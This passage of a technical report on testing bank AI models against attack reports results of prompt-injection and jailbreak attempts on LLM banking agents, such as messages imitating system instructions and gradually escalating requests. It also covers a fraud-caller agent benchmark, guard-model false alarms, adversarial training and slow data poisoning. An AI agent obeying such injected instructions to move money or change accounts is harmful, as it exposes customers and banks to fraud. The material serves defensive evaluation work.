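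The table gives results for six of the ten models. The last column counts a vulnerability if at least one of the eight techniques worked.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

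The last column is more useful to a bank, because a fraudster who fails with one story can try another. Haiku resisted slightly more attacks than Sonnet but had more exploitable vulnerabilities. If each attack on Haiku had independently had a 6.7% chance of success, eight tries would have exploited about 43% of the vulnerabilities. The actual figure of 26.2% suggests that the failures were concentrated in certain tasks, which a bank could take away from the agent.

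All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages can't be applied to current agents. The large differences between models are more likely to persist. Messages that imitated system instructions worked 64.5% of the time on Qwen3-Max and 3.7% on Haiku. Sonnet was weakest against requests that escalated gradually, which worked 14.0% of the time. A bank that changes the model behind its agent therefore can't rely on the old attack results or the old list of the most dangerous techniques.

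Yang and colleagues also report that insurance tasks were the most vulnerable and credit tasks among the least, but this finding is doubtful because their list of scenarios puts supply-chain credit review and online loan collection under insurance, and automated review of insurance claims under credit. The published percentages fit the sizes of these groups, so the error probably affects the results as well as the list.

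A bank could add a guard, a second model that screens messages for attacks. The best of the three guards tested, LLaMA Guard 4, detected 61.1% of attacks but also flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were attacks, it would catch about 61 of them and raise nearly 29,900 false alarms, for a precision of 0.2%. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests (43.9%) than of attacks (37.4%).

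The researchers used their 107 legitimate requests to measure how often the guards raised false alarms, not how often the agents completed the requests, so an agent that refused every request would have had a perfect score. Yang and colleagues partly attribute the Claude models' low rates to their tendency to ask for clarification instead of acting, which would be safer for the bank but could irritate its customers.

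### Callers who change their approach

Another benchmark, by Pai and Xian (2026), tests AI agents in customer service. It is also called *FraudBench* but is unrelated to the tests of altered loan and card records. The agent has 17 tools for actions such as changing contact details or moving money, and 698 internal policy documents. A second language model plays the caller, with a secret goal and instructions to change approach if the first attempt fails.

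The correct action often depends on what happened earlier in the call. A transfer between a customer's own accounts is normally fine, but the agent should refuse it if the caller has already admitted that the money belongs to other people. A correct recovery code should make the agent suspicious if the caller has just given one that was almost right. A test that gives the agent only the final request would mark the wrong response as correct in these cases.

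Four agents each attempted 107 tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash defended 64.5% of them, Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and gpt-oss-120b 49.5%. The agents' average success rate was 60% on the 90 ordinary tasks and 37% on the 17 longer attacks, in which an earlier event makes a later request unsafe.

The four agents did worst on money mules, people who let criminals move funds through their accounts, defending against just 5 of 36 attempts. Better identity checks would not help much here, because a mule can be the real owner of the account and pass every face and document check. When a scammer had persuaded a genuine customer to make a payment, the agents defended against 14 of 36 attempts, almost as poor a result as on the longer attacks. But they defended against 30 of 36 card-fraud attempts, where the policies include definite rules on locked cards and PINs.

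The main runs, including the one with the best score, gave the agent the relevant policy documents whenever it searched. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the right policy among all 698, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Pai and Xian attribute the drop to poor searching. This is plausible, but they ran each task only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

These percentages aren't comparable with those from *FinVault*, and they don't measure how often money would have been lost. Pai and Xian designed their benchmark to check tool calls and account changes, but they scored the published runs using only a language model that read the transcripts. That judge could miss a harmful action if the agent's reply was reassuring. It could also fail an agent that protected the money, because the agent had to meet every requirement for the task, including giving the right reason for a referral.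 Tasks had about three requirements each. An agent that independently met each of three requirements 87% of the time would pass 66% of tasks, close to the best score in the study.

The same small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, played the caller and judged the transcripts. Pai and Xian chose it as the caller because models with stronger safety training often refused to act as fraudsters. Testers should check for such refusals, since an attack that never happened scores the same as a successful defence. An independent repeat may also be worthwhile, because both researchers work for LeanMCP, whose software carried the model traffic. Google Cloud also paid for computing, and a Google model won the comparison.

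The published runs also included no honest customers. Pai and Xian plan to add them, and pairing each attack with a legitimate request would make the test much harder to game. In one conversation, the caller would admit that the money belongs to someone else and then ask for a transfer. In the other, a customer with the same balance would ask for the same transfer without the admission. The agent would get credit only if the first transfer didn't go through and the second did, so an agent that always refuses or always obeys would score zero.

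## Turning test results into a release decision

An attack test produces a count, such as the number of disguised applications a model declined. Before anyone sees the result, the bank should write a rule that turns the count into a release decision. Otherwise, it can usually find a rule that its model passes.

Suppose a lender attacks a new credit model with 450 disguised applications from people who would never repay. Of these, 400 use false payslips, and the model declines 360. The other 50 use stolen identities, and it declines 40. Robust recall is 400 out of 450, or 88.9%. The old model, attacked in the same way, declined 410, or 91.1%. Four common kinds of rule give different answers:

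| Criterion | The lender's rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute floor | Robust recall of at least 85% | Pass |
| Comparison | Robust recall no lower than the old model's | Fail |
| Ceiling on expected loss under attack | At most $500,000 a year | Fail, at $550,000 |
| Documented judgement | A committee accepts the weaknesses and the controls that compensate for them | Release, if the lender checks incomes |

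### Floors and comparisons

A minimum robustness score is the easiest release rule to explain and audit. The rule must specify the attacks, the budget and the permitted false-alarm rate, because the same model can score very differently when these change.

Developers can game a recall floor by training the model on the attack they expect in the test. In the peer-to-peer lending study by Niewzwaag and colleagues, one model caught 94% of defaulters disguised by the attack it had trained on, but only 68% of undisguised defaulters. It would pass a 90% floor if tested only on that attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems* (Kapdi, 2026) describes a classifier that identifies which type of attack altered a payment record, so attacks evidently leave traces that a model can learn. A better floor applies to the model's lowest recall across unaltered cases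 and several attacks, at least one of which is kept secret from the developers.

A team can also get an inadequate model through the gate by submitting new versions until one passes. If each of five inadequate versions has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. Reviewers should therefore count every submission and test each one on fresh cases.

Comparison with the old model avoids the problem of choosing a number, but an average can hide new weaknesses. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, found that image classifiers with better overall robustness still fell to some attacks that their predecessors had resisted. They call these cases robustness negative flips, and measure them as

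RNF = (number of cases where the old model resists and the new one fails) / m

where m is the number of cases tested. The old model "resists" only if the tester finds no successful attack on that case within the budget, and the tester must search again for attacks on the new model. Replaying the old attacks would flatter the new model, since an attacker had tuned them to its predecessor.

In the lender's test, suppose the new model approves 30 applications that the old one declined and declines 20 that the old one approved. The RNF is then 6.7%, although robust recall falls by only 2.2 percentage points. The 30 matter because applicants the old model declined may resubmit the same applications, which the new model would approve. However, if the models were equally robust, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur by chance about one time in five.

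A rule that blocks release only after a statistically significant decline would therefore allow this model's release. It would also make small tests easier to pass, because almost no decline is significant in them. The bank should instead require evidence that any decline is smaller than a stated margin. It should measure that decline from a fixed baseline, because allowing a drop of two percentage points from each release to the next would permit a loss of ten points over five releases.

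### Expected loss under attack

Recall gives every missed case the same weight. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, object that a fraudster gains far more from a $2,000 payment than from a $200 one. In their framework, the attacker attacks only if the gain minus the cost of the changes exceeds some margin. They found that defences that treat all cases equally can weaken a model against attackers who care about profit.

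A rule in money can take account of this. Expected loss under attack over a year is

L = Σ aₖ · sₖ · EADₖ · LGDₖ

where aₖ is the expected number of attempts of type k and sₖ is the share that succeed. EAD, exposure at default, is the amount outstanding when the borrower stops paying, and LGD, loss given default, is the share the lender never recovers. The usual credit formula starts with the probability of default, but these borrowers never intend to repay, so the uncertain part is whether they get the loan.

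The lender expects 400 false payslips and 50 stolen identities a year. It would lose 90% of an average $10,000 loan to the first group and 95% of a $20,000 loan to the second:

400 × 0.10 × $10,000 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.20 × $20,000 × 0.95 = $550,000

The number of attempts is the least reliable figure in the calculation and the easiest to manipulate. Last year's count is a poor guide to how many people will try once word spreads that false payslips work. A developer who assumes 300 attempts instead of 400 reduces the estimated loss to $460,000, and the model passes. The break-even point, here 344 false payslips a year, is more informative to report. The committee can then discuss whether it expects the number to stay below that.

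Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, measured expected loss differently. Baviskar trained a small neural network on an unnamed credit-default data set and attacked it with full knowledge of the model. The attack took ten steps along the gradient and moved each input by up to 0.05 on a standardised scale.

| Measure | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.735 | 0.658 |
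| Accuracy | 81.3% | 74.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss (notional units) | 15,071 | 15,841 |
| Loss exceeded 5% of the time | 37,376 | 38,141 |

Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, nearly doubled, which matters to a lender that uses the predictions to set interest rates or reserves. Baviskar also reports that differences between applicant groups in predicted risk and error rates widened under attack, but gives no figures.

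The 5% rise in expected loss does not estimate what fraudsters would take. Baviskar calculated it from the model's own default probabilities, and the attack pushed every prediction away from the truth. Making defaulters look safer lowers this measure, so the rise must have come from making good borrowers look riskier, which no applicant would want.

The loss calculation has to use the true outcomes of the test cases, because an attack that lowers the model's predicted risk also lowers any loss calculated from its predictions. For example, ten people each borrow $10,000, with nothing recoverable after a default. The model gives the one future defaulter a 60% risk and the other nine 10% each, for an expected loss of $15,000. If the defaulter submits a false payslip and the predicted risk drops to 40%, the expected loss falls to $13,000, although the lender is now more likely to approve a bad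 loan. The attack would therefore make it easier for the model to meet a ceiling on expected loss.

The paper's formula for the best decision threshold is also wrong. If a missed default costs nine times as much as wrongly refusing a good borrower, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The published formula has the cost of the missed default in the numerator, which gives 9/(1 + 9), or 90%.

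### Judgement and its paper trail

Some results don't fit a numerical rule. For example, a money-laundering test covers only the schemes its designers invented, and a bank may need to replace a failing model quickly even though its successor has a known weakness. In such cases, a committee can release the model by relying on compensating controls, which are checks outside the model that limit the damage from its errors.

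This criterion is the most flexible and the easiest to abuse, because almost any weakness can sound acceptable when paired with a promise of "enhanced monitoring". The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023), which supervises British banks, expects a bank's board to set thresholds for acceptable performance and tolerance for errors. It also expects exceptions for using a model to be temporary and supported by senior management. If staff adjust a model's output, the bank should show results with and without the adjustment and consider whether repeated adjustments for the same limitation point to a flawed design.

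For an attack test, the record should name the weakness, the control, the person responsible and the date permission expires. The tester should also attack the system with the control switched on, because an untested control, such as a manual review, may stop very little.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester makes 300 attacks on a fraud model and none succeeds. If each attack independently has a chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

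p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the tester can report a 95% upper bound of about 1%. With a higher success rate, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. A handy approximation is 3/n for n failed attacks. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a success, and a single success in 300 raises it from 1% to about 1.6%.

An attack success rate of 1% can still be unsafe, because a gang that made 300 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

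The calculation also requires independent attempts. If the tester made 300 variations on ten stolen-card histories, the evidence could be closer to that from ten independent attempts than from 300. Attackers who learn violate this assumption more seriously, because each answer changes what they try next. In the *FRAUD-RLA* simulation, the learning attacker averaged 15% success over its first 300 attempts against a random forest, but its later averages imply a rate of about 88% over the last 3,000 of its 4,000 attempts. A confidence interval calculated from the first 300 attempts would have been narrow and far below the later rate.

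For such an attacker, the tester should count campaigns, each of which is one attacker starting from nothing with a fixed budget of cards and attempts. If the tester splits the 300 attempts into ten separate campaigns of 30 and all ten fail, the upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is 26%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 failed campaigns. Even then, the bound covers only attackers who learn the way the simulated one does and stop after 30 attempts.

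### Adversarial training and what it costs

When a model fails, developers often turn first to adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce its average error on past records. Adversarial training reduces its error on the worst version of each record that an attacker could submit:

minimise over θ: Σ max ℓ(f_θ(x′), y), with x′ ranging over F(x)

F(x) is the set of permitted alterations of record x, y is the true outcome and ℓ measures the error. The developer attacks the current model, trains it on the altered records with their true outcomes, then attacks the updated model and repeats. Finding the true maximum is usually impractical, so the model learns to resist the attack the developer used.

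Niewzwaag and colleagues tested how well that resistance extends to other kinds of alteration. They trained logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on Lending Club loans. They trained each model once normally and five times with altered records making up a fifth of the training data, using four kinds of alteration and a mixture of them. They then tested every version against every kind. The table gives the transformer's recall of defaulters, with its accuracy on unaltered loans in the last column. "One-step" is a single move of fixed size along the gradient, "smallest change" searches for the nearest point where the decision flips, and "random" sets some values to extremes.

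| Trained on | Unaltered | One-step | Smallest change | Random | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans only | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| One-step attack | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| Smallest-change attack | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% | 83.5% |
| Mixture | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 82.5% |

The mixture looks best for a release decision because its lowest recall is 72.8%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training. The 50.5% is uncertain because a second set of averages in the paper's appendix gives 60.2%, but the mixture's lowest recall is higher than both figures.

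Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce ordinary performance in the two more complex models. The accuracy results support this conclusion, but the recall results are less reassuring. After one-step training, the transformer's accuracy on unaltered loans rose by two percentage points, but it caught about 900 fewer of roughly 12,300 defaulters and wrongly flagged about 2,300 fewer good borrowers. The area under the ROC curve barely changed (0.905 to 0.901), so the model ranked loans about as well as before but flagged fewer of them at the same threshold. A bank that retrains this way should choose its threshold again before comparing models.

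Another problem with the very high recall in the one-step column is that the attack cannot have targeted the model being tested. Logistic regression trained on the one-step attack caught 71.0% of unaltered defaulters and 86.8% of disguised ones. But a step along a logistic regression's own gradient towards "will repay" can only lower the predicted risk of default, so it cannot raise recall. The attack presumably targeted the model before retraining. A fraudster would adapt to the new model, so these figures are poor evidence for a release.

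The researchers repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another American platform, where the models were much weaker to begin with. The one-step attack cut the neural network's area under the ROC curve from 0.698 to 0.588. After training on attacked loans, the network scored 0.811 on them, again higher than on unaltered loans. Niewzwaag and colleagues regard training on the smallest-change attack as real hardening, but on Prosper the network trained this way also scored higher on attacked loans (0.756) than on unaltered ones (0.697).

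Baviskar's results for adversarial training are more modest. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.735 to about 0.743 on unaltered records and from 0.658 to about 0.666 under attack, so the attack still lowered it by about 0.077. Calibration error under attack fell from 0.081 to about 0.03. A lender would need the retrained model's calibration on unaltered records to set interest rates, but Baviskar does not report it.

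Evidence on gaps between groups comes mainly from outside lending. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) used records of 45,222 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. The models did not see each person's sex. Unlike the lending study, this one attacked each trained model directly. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for high and low earners) and the gap, in percentage points, between how often men and women received the favourable prediction, with men receiving it more often.

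| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, unaltered | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Gap, unaltered | Gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Neural network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 |

Adversarial training largely kept the attack from widening the gap, but it barely reduced the existing gap. For logistic regression, it may also have widened another kind of gap. Among people who actually had high incomes, men's advantage in receiving the correct prediction grew from 12 to 17 points on unaltered records. This increase is uncertain because the experiment had only three runs and the measure varied by more than four points between them.

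Rivas and Frank then added a limit on the difference in average scores between men and women. At a middle setting, the gap in favourable predictions on unaltered records fell to 9 or 10 points. Among real high earners, however, the advantage switched to women, by 3 points for logistic regression and 9 for the network. The limit also lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

Two groups can have the same approval rate even when applicants who would repay are less likely to be approved in one group than in the other. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay, and the lender approves 40 from each. If all 40 approvals in one group go to people who would repay, but only 20 do in the other, the approval rate among people who would repay is 80% in the first group and 40% in the second. A lender that retrains a model for robustness should therefore compare each group's overall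 approval rate and its approval rate among applicants who would repay, before and after retraining, on both unaltered and attacked applications.

### After a failed test

Retraining is only one option, and the table applies several to the lender's $550,000 problem. Their effects in the table are invented, and a real bank would have to measure them.

| Option | Assumed effect | Expected loss a year |
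|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | 6% of false payslips succeed, down from 10% | $406,000 |
| Verify stated income | 2% of false payslips succeed | $262,000 |
| Halve loans where income is unverified | Average false-payslip loan falls to $5,000 | $370,000 |
| Manually review borderline approvals | Staff stop half of the false payslips that the model approves | $370,000 |
| Lend only to existing customers at first | Attempts of both types fall by 90% | $55,000 |

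Retraining changes decisions for every applicant and requires a new validation. During retraining, developers can penalize the new model for failing against attacks the old one resisted. Angioni and colleagues did this with image classifiers and reduced negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Retraining conveniently leaves the rest of the system unchanged, but a false payslip remains useful to anyone who finds a different way past the model.

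Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend verifying inputs through plausibility checks and comparison with external records, especially for the features that influence the model most. Applicants with informal earnings may have no record to check, so the lender needs another way to handle their applications. Removing stated income from the model would prevent this particular attack, but it would also discard useful information about honest applicants, and those with short credit histories could be hurt most.

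Lower limits help even if the attack keeps succeeding, because they reduce how much the attacker can steal. For cards, the limit has to apply to total spending over a period, since a thief can split a purchase to stay below a limit on single payments. This control also inconveniences honest customers who need to spend more than the limit.

Manual review makes the most sense just above the cut-off, where applicants who have altered their applications as little as possible tend to score. If reviewing 2,000 borderline approvals costs $30 each, the lender spends $60,000 to prevent $180,000 of losses. The benefit could shrink once fraudsters learn to overstate their income by enough to score above the borderline band. Reviewers also need evidence the model lacked, because a person who sees only the same false payslip may well make the same mistake.

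A restricted release lets a bank learn how a model performs while limiting the risk. For models with significant deficiencies, the Prudential Regulation Authority's suggestions include allowing use only under strict controls and banning use for particular purposes. However, if the bank releases a model only to existing customers, a good record with them is weak evidence of how it will perform with strangers, who have more reason to attack it. The bank should repeat the attack test before it lifts the restriction.

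### Models the bank cannot inspect

Many banks buy their fraud scores or identity checks from a vendor. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but says the principles of model risk management still apply, including validation by the bank or an outside party. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to make sure that vendor models have been validated to the banks' own standards, and to monitor performance using their own outcomes.

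A bank can run query-only attacks without seeing inside the model. It needs the vendor's permission, a test copy of the version it will use, and enough queries for a meaningful bound. It should test with its own thresholds and customer data, since a vendor's figure for another bank's settings may not apply. If the test copy returns a detailed score but customers see only acceptance or refusal, the bank should test once using the score and once using only the decision.

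Failing to break a model without full access to it is weaker evidence of robustness than failing with full access. The bank could train a substitute model and attack that, but attacks transfer between models too unreliably for a failed attack to show much. A better solution is for an independent laboratory to attack the real model under a confidentiality agreement and give the bank the results. The bank should ask for the threat model, the number of attempts and every attack category the model failed, because a vendor's summary can easily leave out the worst failure.

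A single bank's test will also miss a risk created by shared models. If 20 banks use the same fraud model and each blocks an attacker after 30 attempts, the attacker could still make 600 attempts in total and use what worked at one bank against the others. Only the vendor can see all of those attempts, so the contract should require it to warn its clients about successful attacks and announce model changes before they take effect.

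Some vendors will refuse any attack testing. The bank then cannot measure robust recall to compare with a floor or with the old model, or measure the success rate used in the loss formula. It can still assume a pessimistic success rate and base its limits on that. If it caps annual losses at $100,000, expects 200 attempts a year and assumes that half will succeed, it can afford to lose $1,000 per successful attack. If that limit is too low for the product to be useful, the bank has a good reason to choose another vendor.

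## How robustness changes after release

A release decision is based on robust recall measured before the model is used with real customers. That figure can become wrong in several ways, most of which involve no change to the model.

Customers change their habits. If someone who used to spend €50 at a time now spends €300, a thief's €250 payment no longer stands out. Attackers also learn which attempts get through. The launderers modelled in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* switch intermediaries or open replacement accounts when their accounts are frozen.

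Upstream changes are easier to overlook. Suppose a lender buys income checks from an outside service, and the lender's software uses the income the applicant typed whenever the service is down. During an outage, applicants can manipulate an input they normally can't change. The model's accuracy hardly changes, because most applicants tell the truth. A vendor can cause a similar problem by retraining its device-risk score, because the values the lender's model receives in that field then have a different meaning.

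Changing a model's alert threshold can reduce its robustness more than its ordinary performance. In an invented example, a bank raises its fraud threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 because staff cannot keep up with the alerts. Undisguised frauds mostly score above 0.80, so recall on them falls only from 90% to 88%. Many of the disguised frauds that the model used to catch scored just above 0.50, so recall on disguised frauds falls from 70% to 45%. The bank's regular reports would show only fewer false alarms and almost unchanged recall.

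Retraining is the remaining route, and it can push robustness either way.

### Splitting a change into its causes

Suppose a fraud model has a robust recall of 70% at release (all figures in this example are invented). Six months later, the tester runs the original attacks again on recent payments and gets 66%. With the methods that fraudsters have developed since, the figure is 48%. The bank retrains, and the new model scores 61% on the same payments and methods. The net fall is 9 points:

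61 − 70 = (66 − 70) + (48 − 66) + (61 − 48) = −4 − 18 + 13

A bank that took only the first and last measurements would see a mild decline, but would not know that it had been catching fewer than half of the disguised frauds for some time before the retraining.

The split depends on the order of the steps. To see why, the tester also runs the old attacks on the retrained model and gets 68%. All four figures below use recent payments.

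| Model | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 66% | 48% |
| Retrained model | 68% | 61% |

Retraining adds 13 points against the new attacks but only 2 against the old ones. If the tester counts the retraining before the new attacks, the same fall of 9 points becomes −4, +2 and −7, and the effect of the new attacks appears less than half as large. Both splits are correct. The first measures how much retraining helps against today's attacks, and the second measures how much the new attacks hurt the model the bank now runs. Averaging the two orders gives −12.5 for the attacks and +7.5 for retraining, which weights both orders equally but measures neither of these effects.

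Covering every order of three changes takes 2³, or eight, measurements, and five changes would take 32. It is much easier to avoid changing several things in the same week.

The table is a small version of a drift matrix. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, define one as

Mᵢⱼ = performance of the model trained up to period i on data from period j

A bank can use the same layout for robust recall, with a row for each model version and a column for each dated set of attacks. As in any comparison of versions, the bank has to run each attack method again from scratch on every version.

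### Higher accuracy, weaker resistance

Because disguised frauds are usually a small share of all fraud, overall recall can rise while robust recall falls. In another invented example, 10% of frauds are disguised. Retraining raises recall on the other 90% from 80% to 86% but lowers it on the disguised ones from 70% to 40%. Overall recall rises from 79% to 81.4%, so the new version looks like an improvement.

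Something similar happened in an experiment on Android malware, which is only an analogy for bank fraud but is much better documented. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) maintained seven malware detectors in five ways over three years. Monthly updates used 400 apps, chosen mainly because the detector classified them with low confidence. The attacker was a program trained with full access to the original detector before the three years began and not updated afterwards.

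| Maintenance | Average F1 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training before release, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, then updates that include attacked apps | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates made the hardened detectors far better at finding malware but also far easier to fool. The updates contained no attacked apps, so they did nothing to preserve the detectors' resistance to attack. A bank that hardens a fraud model once and then retrains it every month on ordinary payments could lose the hardening in the same way, even while its usual metrics improved.

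The 0.6% in the last row is too optimistic as a forecast because the attacker was frozen, and an attacker who keeps learning does better. Elsewhere in the paper, 9.9% of attacks succeeded against hardened detectors, compared with 0.1% here, probably because the attacker there had trained against them.

McFadden and colleagues also measured what happens when only the attacker improves. They hardened detectors against half of the available modifications and then gave the attacker the rest in stages. The attacker's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%, although the detectors had not changed. A third experiment tested fixed detectors on newer malware. The attack succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the detectors' training period, 89.4% of malware from two years later, and 95.4% from three years later. So a model can become easier to fool simply because new cases differ more from its training data.

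Some theory supports including attacks in the updates. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) analyses a version of adversarial training that keeps every added evasion and stops only when the attack finds nothing new. At that point, the model's loss on the enlarged training set is an upper limit on its loss under that attack on the original training cases. The guarantee fails if real attackers find better evasions than the simulated attack does, or if developers remove the added examples or give them less weight. A bank that trains only on the latest twelve months of data removes these examples once they are more than a year old.

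### Outcomes the bank never sees

Retraining needs correct labels, and a model's own decisions determine which labels the bank gets. When the model blocks a payment, the bank doesn't learn whether it was fraudulent. Suppose fraudsters attempt 1,000 payments and the model blocks 700 of them, along with 1,050 honest payments. Cardholders report 240 of the 300 frauds that go through and never notice the other 60, so the bank can confirm only 240 of the 1,000 attempts as fraud.

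If the bank retrains only on completed payments, the new data contains 240 labelled frauds, all of a kind the old model missed. It leaves out the 700 cruder frauds that the old model blocked, so the next model may let similar ones through. The 60 unnoticed frauds are labelled legitimate. If the bank instead labels every blocked payment as fraud, 60% of those labels are wrong, and the new model learns to repeat the old model's mistakes. Staff can call cardholders to find out which blocked payments were fraud, but they have time for only a limited number of calls.

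Lenders observe defaults only among the applicants they approve. If a lender declines everyone with three recent missed payments, its later records include no loans to such applicants and so show no link between three missed payments and default. A model retrained on those records alone could give missed payments little weight and begin approving the applicants the lender used to decline.

Money-laundering labels are less reliable. When an investigator wrongly closes an alert, the account usually goes into the training data as legitimate, and no victim calls to correct the label.

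One remedy is to make random exceptions. A lender could approve a random 1% of the applicants it would normally refuse, for small amounts, and count each one 100 times in training to represent the whole refused group. The lender will lose money on some of these loans, and the estimate will be noisy because it relies on a few heavily weighted borrowers. Letting through payments that a bank would normally block is hard to defend unless the bank covers the customer's loss. Keeping older labelled cases in the training data costs less, but they contain no examples of anything new.

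### Slow poisoning

Missed fraud that enters the training data as legitimate does harm, whether it gets there by accident or through a deliberate attack. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates a thief who controls the online accounts of thirty bank customers. The early frauds resemble each victim's normal transfers. Those the detector misses are treated as legitimate examples at the next retraining, so the detector tolerates somewhat more from those accounts, and the thief steals increasing amounts.

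The experiments used two sets of real transfers with synthetic frauds added, and several types of detector. A thief with complete knowledge of the system went unnoticed and took up to €1 million. When the thief had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attack in 55% to 91% of cases, but often late. Some attacks lasted a couple of months, and the average amount stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342. These totals include whatever the thief would have stolen by evasion alone, so they overstate the effect of the poisoning.

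Lunghi and colleagues argue that poisoning is unrealistic in fraud detection, because even many fraudsters working together could hardly inject enough transactions to influence a model that processes huge numbers of them every day. This argument is strong against attempts to shift the whole model, but weaker against the attack Paladini and colleagues describe, which only needs to change the model's behaviour towards a few victims. Whether such an attack succeeds should depend on how much weight the model gives to each customer's own history, which a bank can check.

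Standard defences, which look for outliers in the training data, fail here because the thief imitates the victim and the poisoned records look ordinary. Overall recall is also a poor way to detect the attack, since the damage affects only thirty accounts and builds slowly. Paladini and colleagues instead altered random legitimate transfers to resemble disguised frauds, and added the ones the detector missed to its training data with the correct label. Against a thief with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely, and otherwise it usually cut the thief's average takings by 32% to 96%. A detector that learned from analysts' feedback improved less and sometimes got worse. False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, which could rule out the defence for a bank whose investigators are already fully occupied.

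A bank can measure its own exposure to mislabelled fraud by running its retraining process twice on a copy of the same months of data. Simulated frauds that the model missed keep the label "legitimate" in the first run and are labelled as fraud in the second. The difference in robust recall between the two models is the damage from the mislabelling, whether or not anyone planned it. The tester should also calculate this difference separately for the affected accounts.

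### Repeated measurements

No public data series appears to track how well a live bank model resists attack over months or years, whether for fraud, credit, money laundering or identity checks. Banks have a reason not to publish which attacks work. In their survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng and colleagues note that proprietary data prevents outsiders from reproducing results, and they list manipulation that persists across model updates as an open problem.

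The existing measurements over time are of ordinary performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows a fraud anomaly detector over four successive periods. Without retraining, its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and its PR-AUC fell by 46%. The share of frauds in the data also fell, from 3.49% to 3.13% between the second and third periods, which by itself lowers PR-AUC, but by far less than 46%. Retrained versions had F1 scores 6% to 10% higher than the static one but still declined. *Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that a model for detecting account takeovers kept its advantage over rivals through four consecutive months, and describes this as robustness. Nobody attacked the model in those months, so the result shows resistance to drift in the fraud that occurred.

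*Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling* (2025), by Persona, a company that sells identity checks, comes closer to what tracking robustness over time would require. Persona divides possible attacks into categories and has people label only the highest-risk cases in each, so that the benchmark stays comparable as attackers adapt.

Malware research has repeated attack tests, which finance lacks. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) updated malware detectors every month from July 2022 to December 2024 and attacked each new version. The attacker knew the model and disguised malicious apps by adding harmless code. In one experiment, the disguised apps never entered the training data. In another, they replaced the originals, and analysts correctly labelled those selected for review. The table shows the share of detected malware that escaped once disguised.

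| Detector | Escaped, disguised apps kept out | Escaped, disguised apps included | F1, no attack | F1, disguised apps included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 79.6% | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| LightGBM | 100% | 80.7% | 38.1 | 9.1 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 100% | 55.4% | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (DRMD) | 100% | 26.0% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

After thirty months of updates that included no disguised apps, the first four detectors had no defence against them. Including disguised apps in the updates helped, but much less for the two tree-based models, the type banks commonly use. The improvement also depended on correct labels, which banks often lack.

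MalSets resists these attacks because it is designed so that adding anything to an app can raise its malware score but never lower it, and this stays true after every update. The constraint reduces accuracy when nobody attacks: a similar model without it has a higher F1, at 48.1. The constraint would help a lender less. A credit model can guarantee that an extra missed payment never lowers the predicted risk, but higher income should lower it, so an applicant could still benefit from overstating income.

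*Breaking the Black Box* (2026) found that attacks on commercial antivirus products also persisted to some extent, losing only a moderate part of their effect over seven months of updates.

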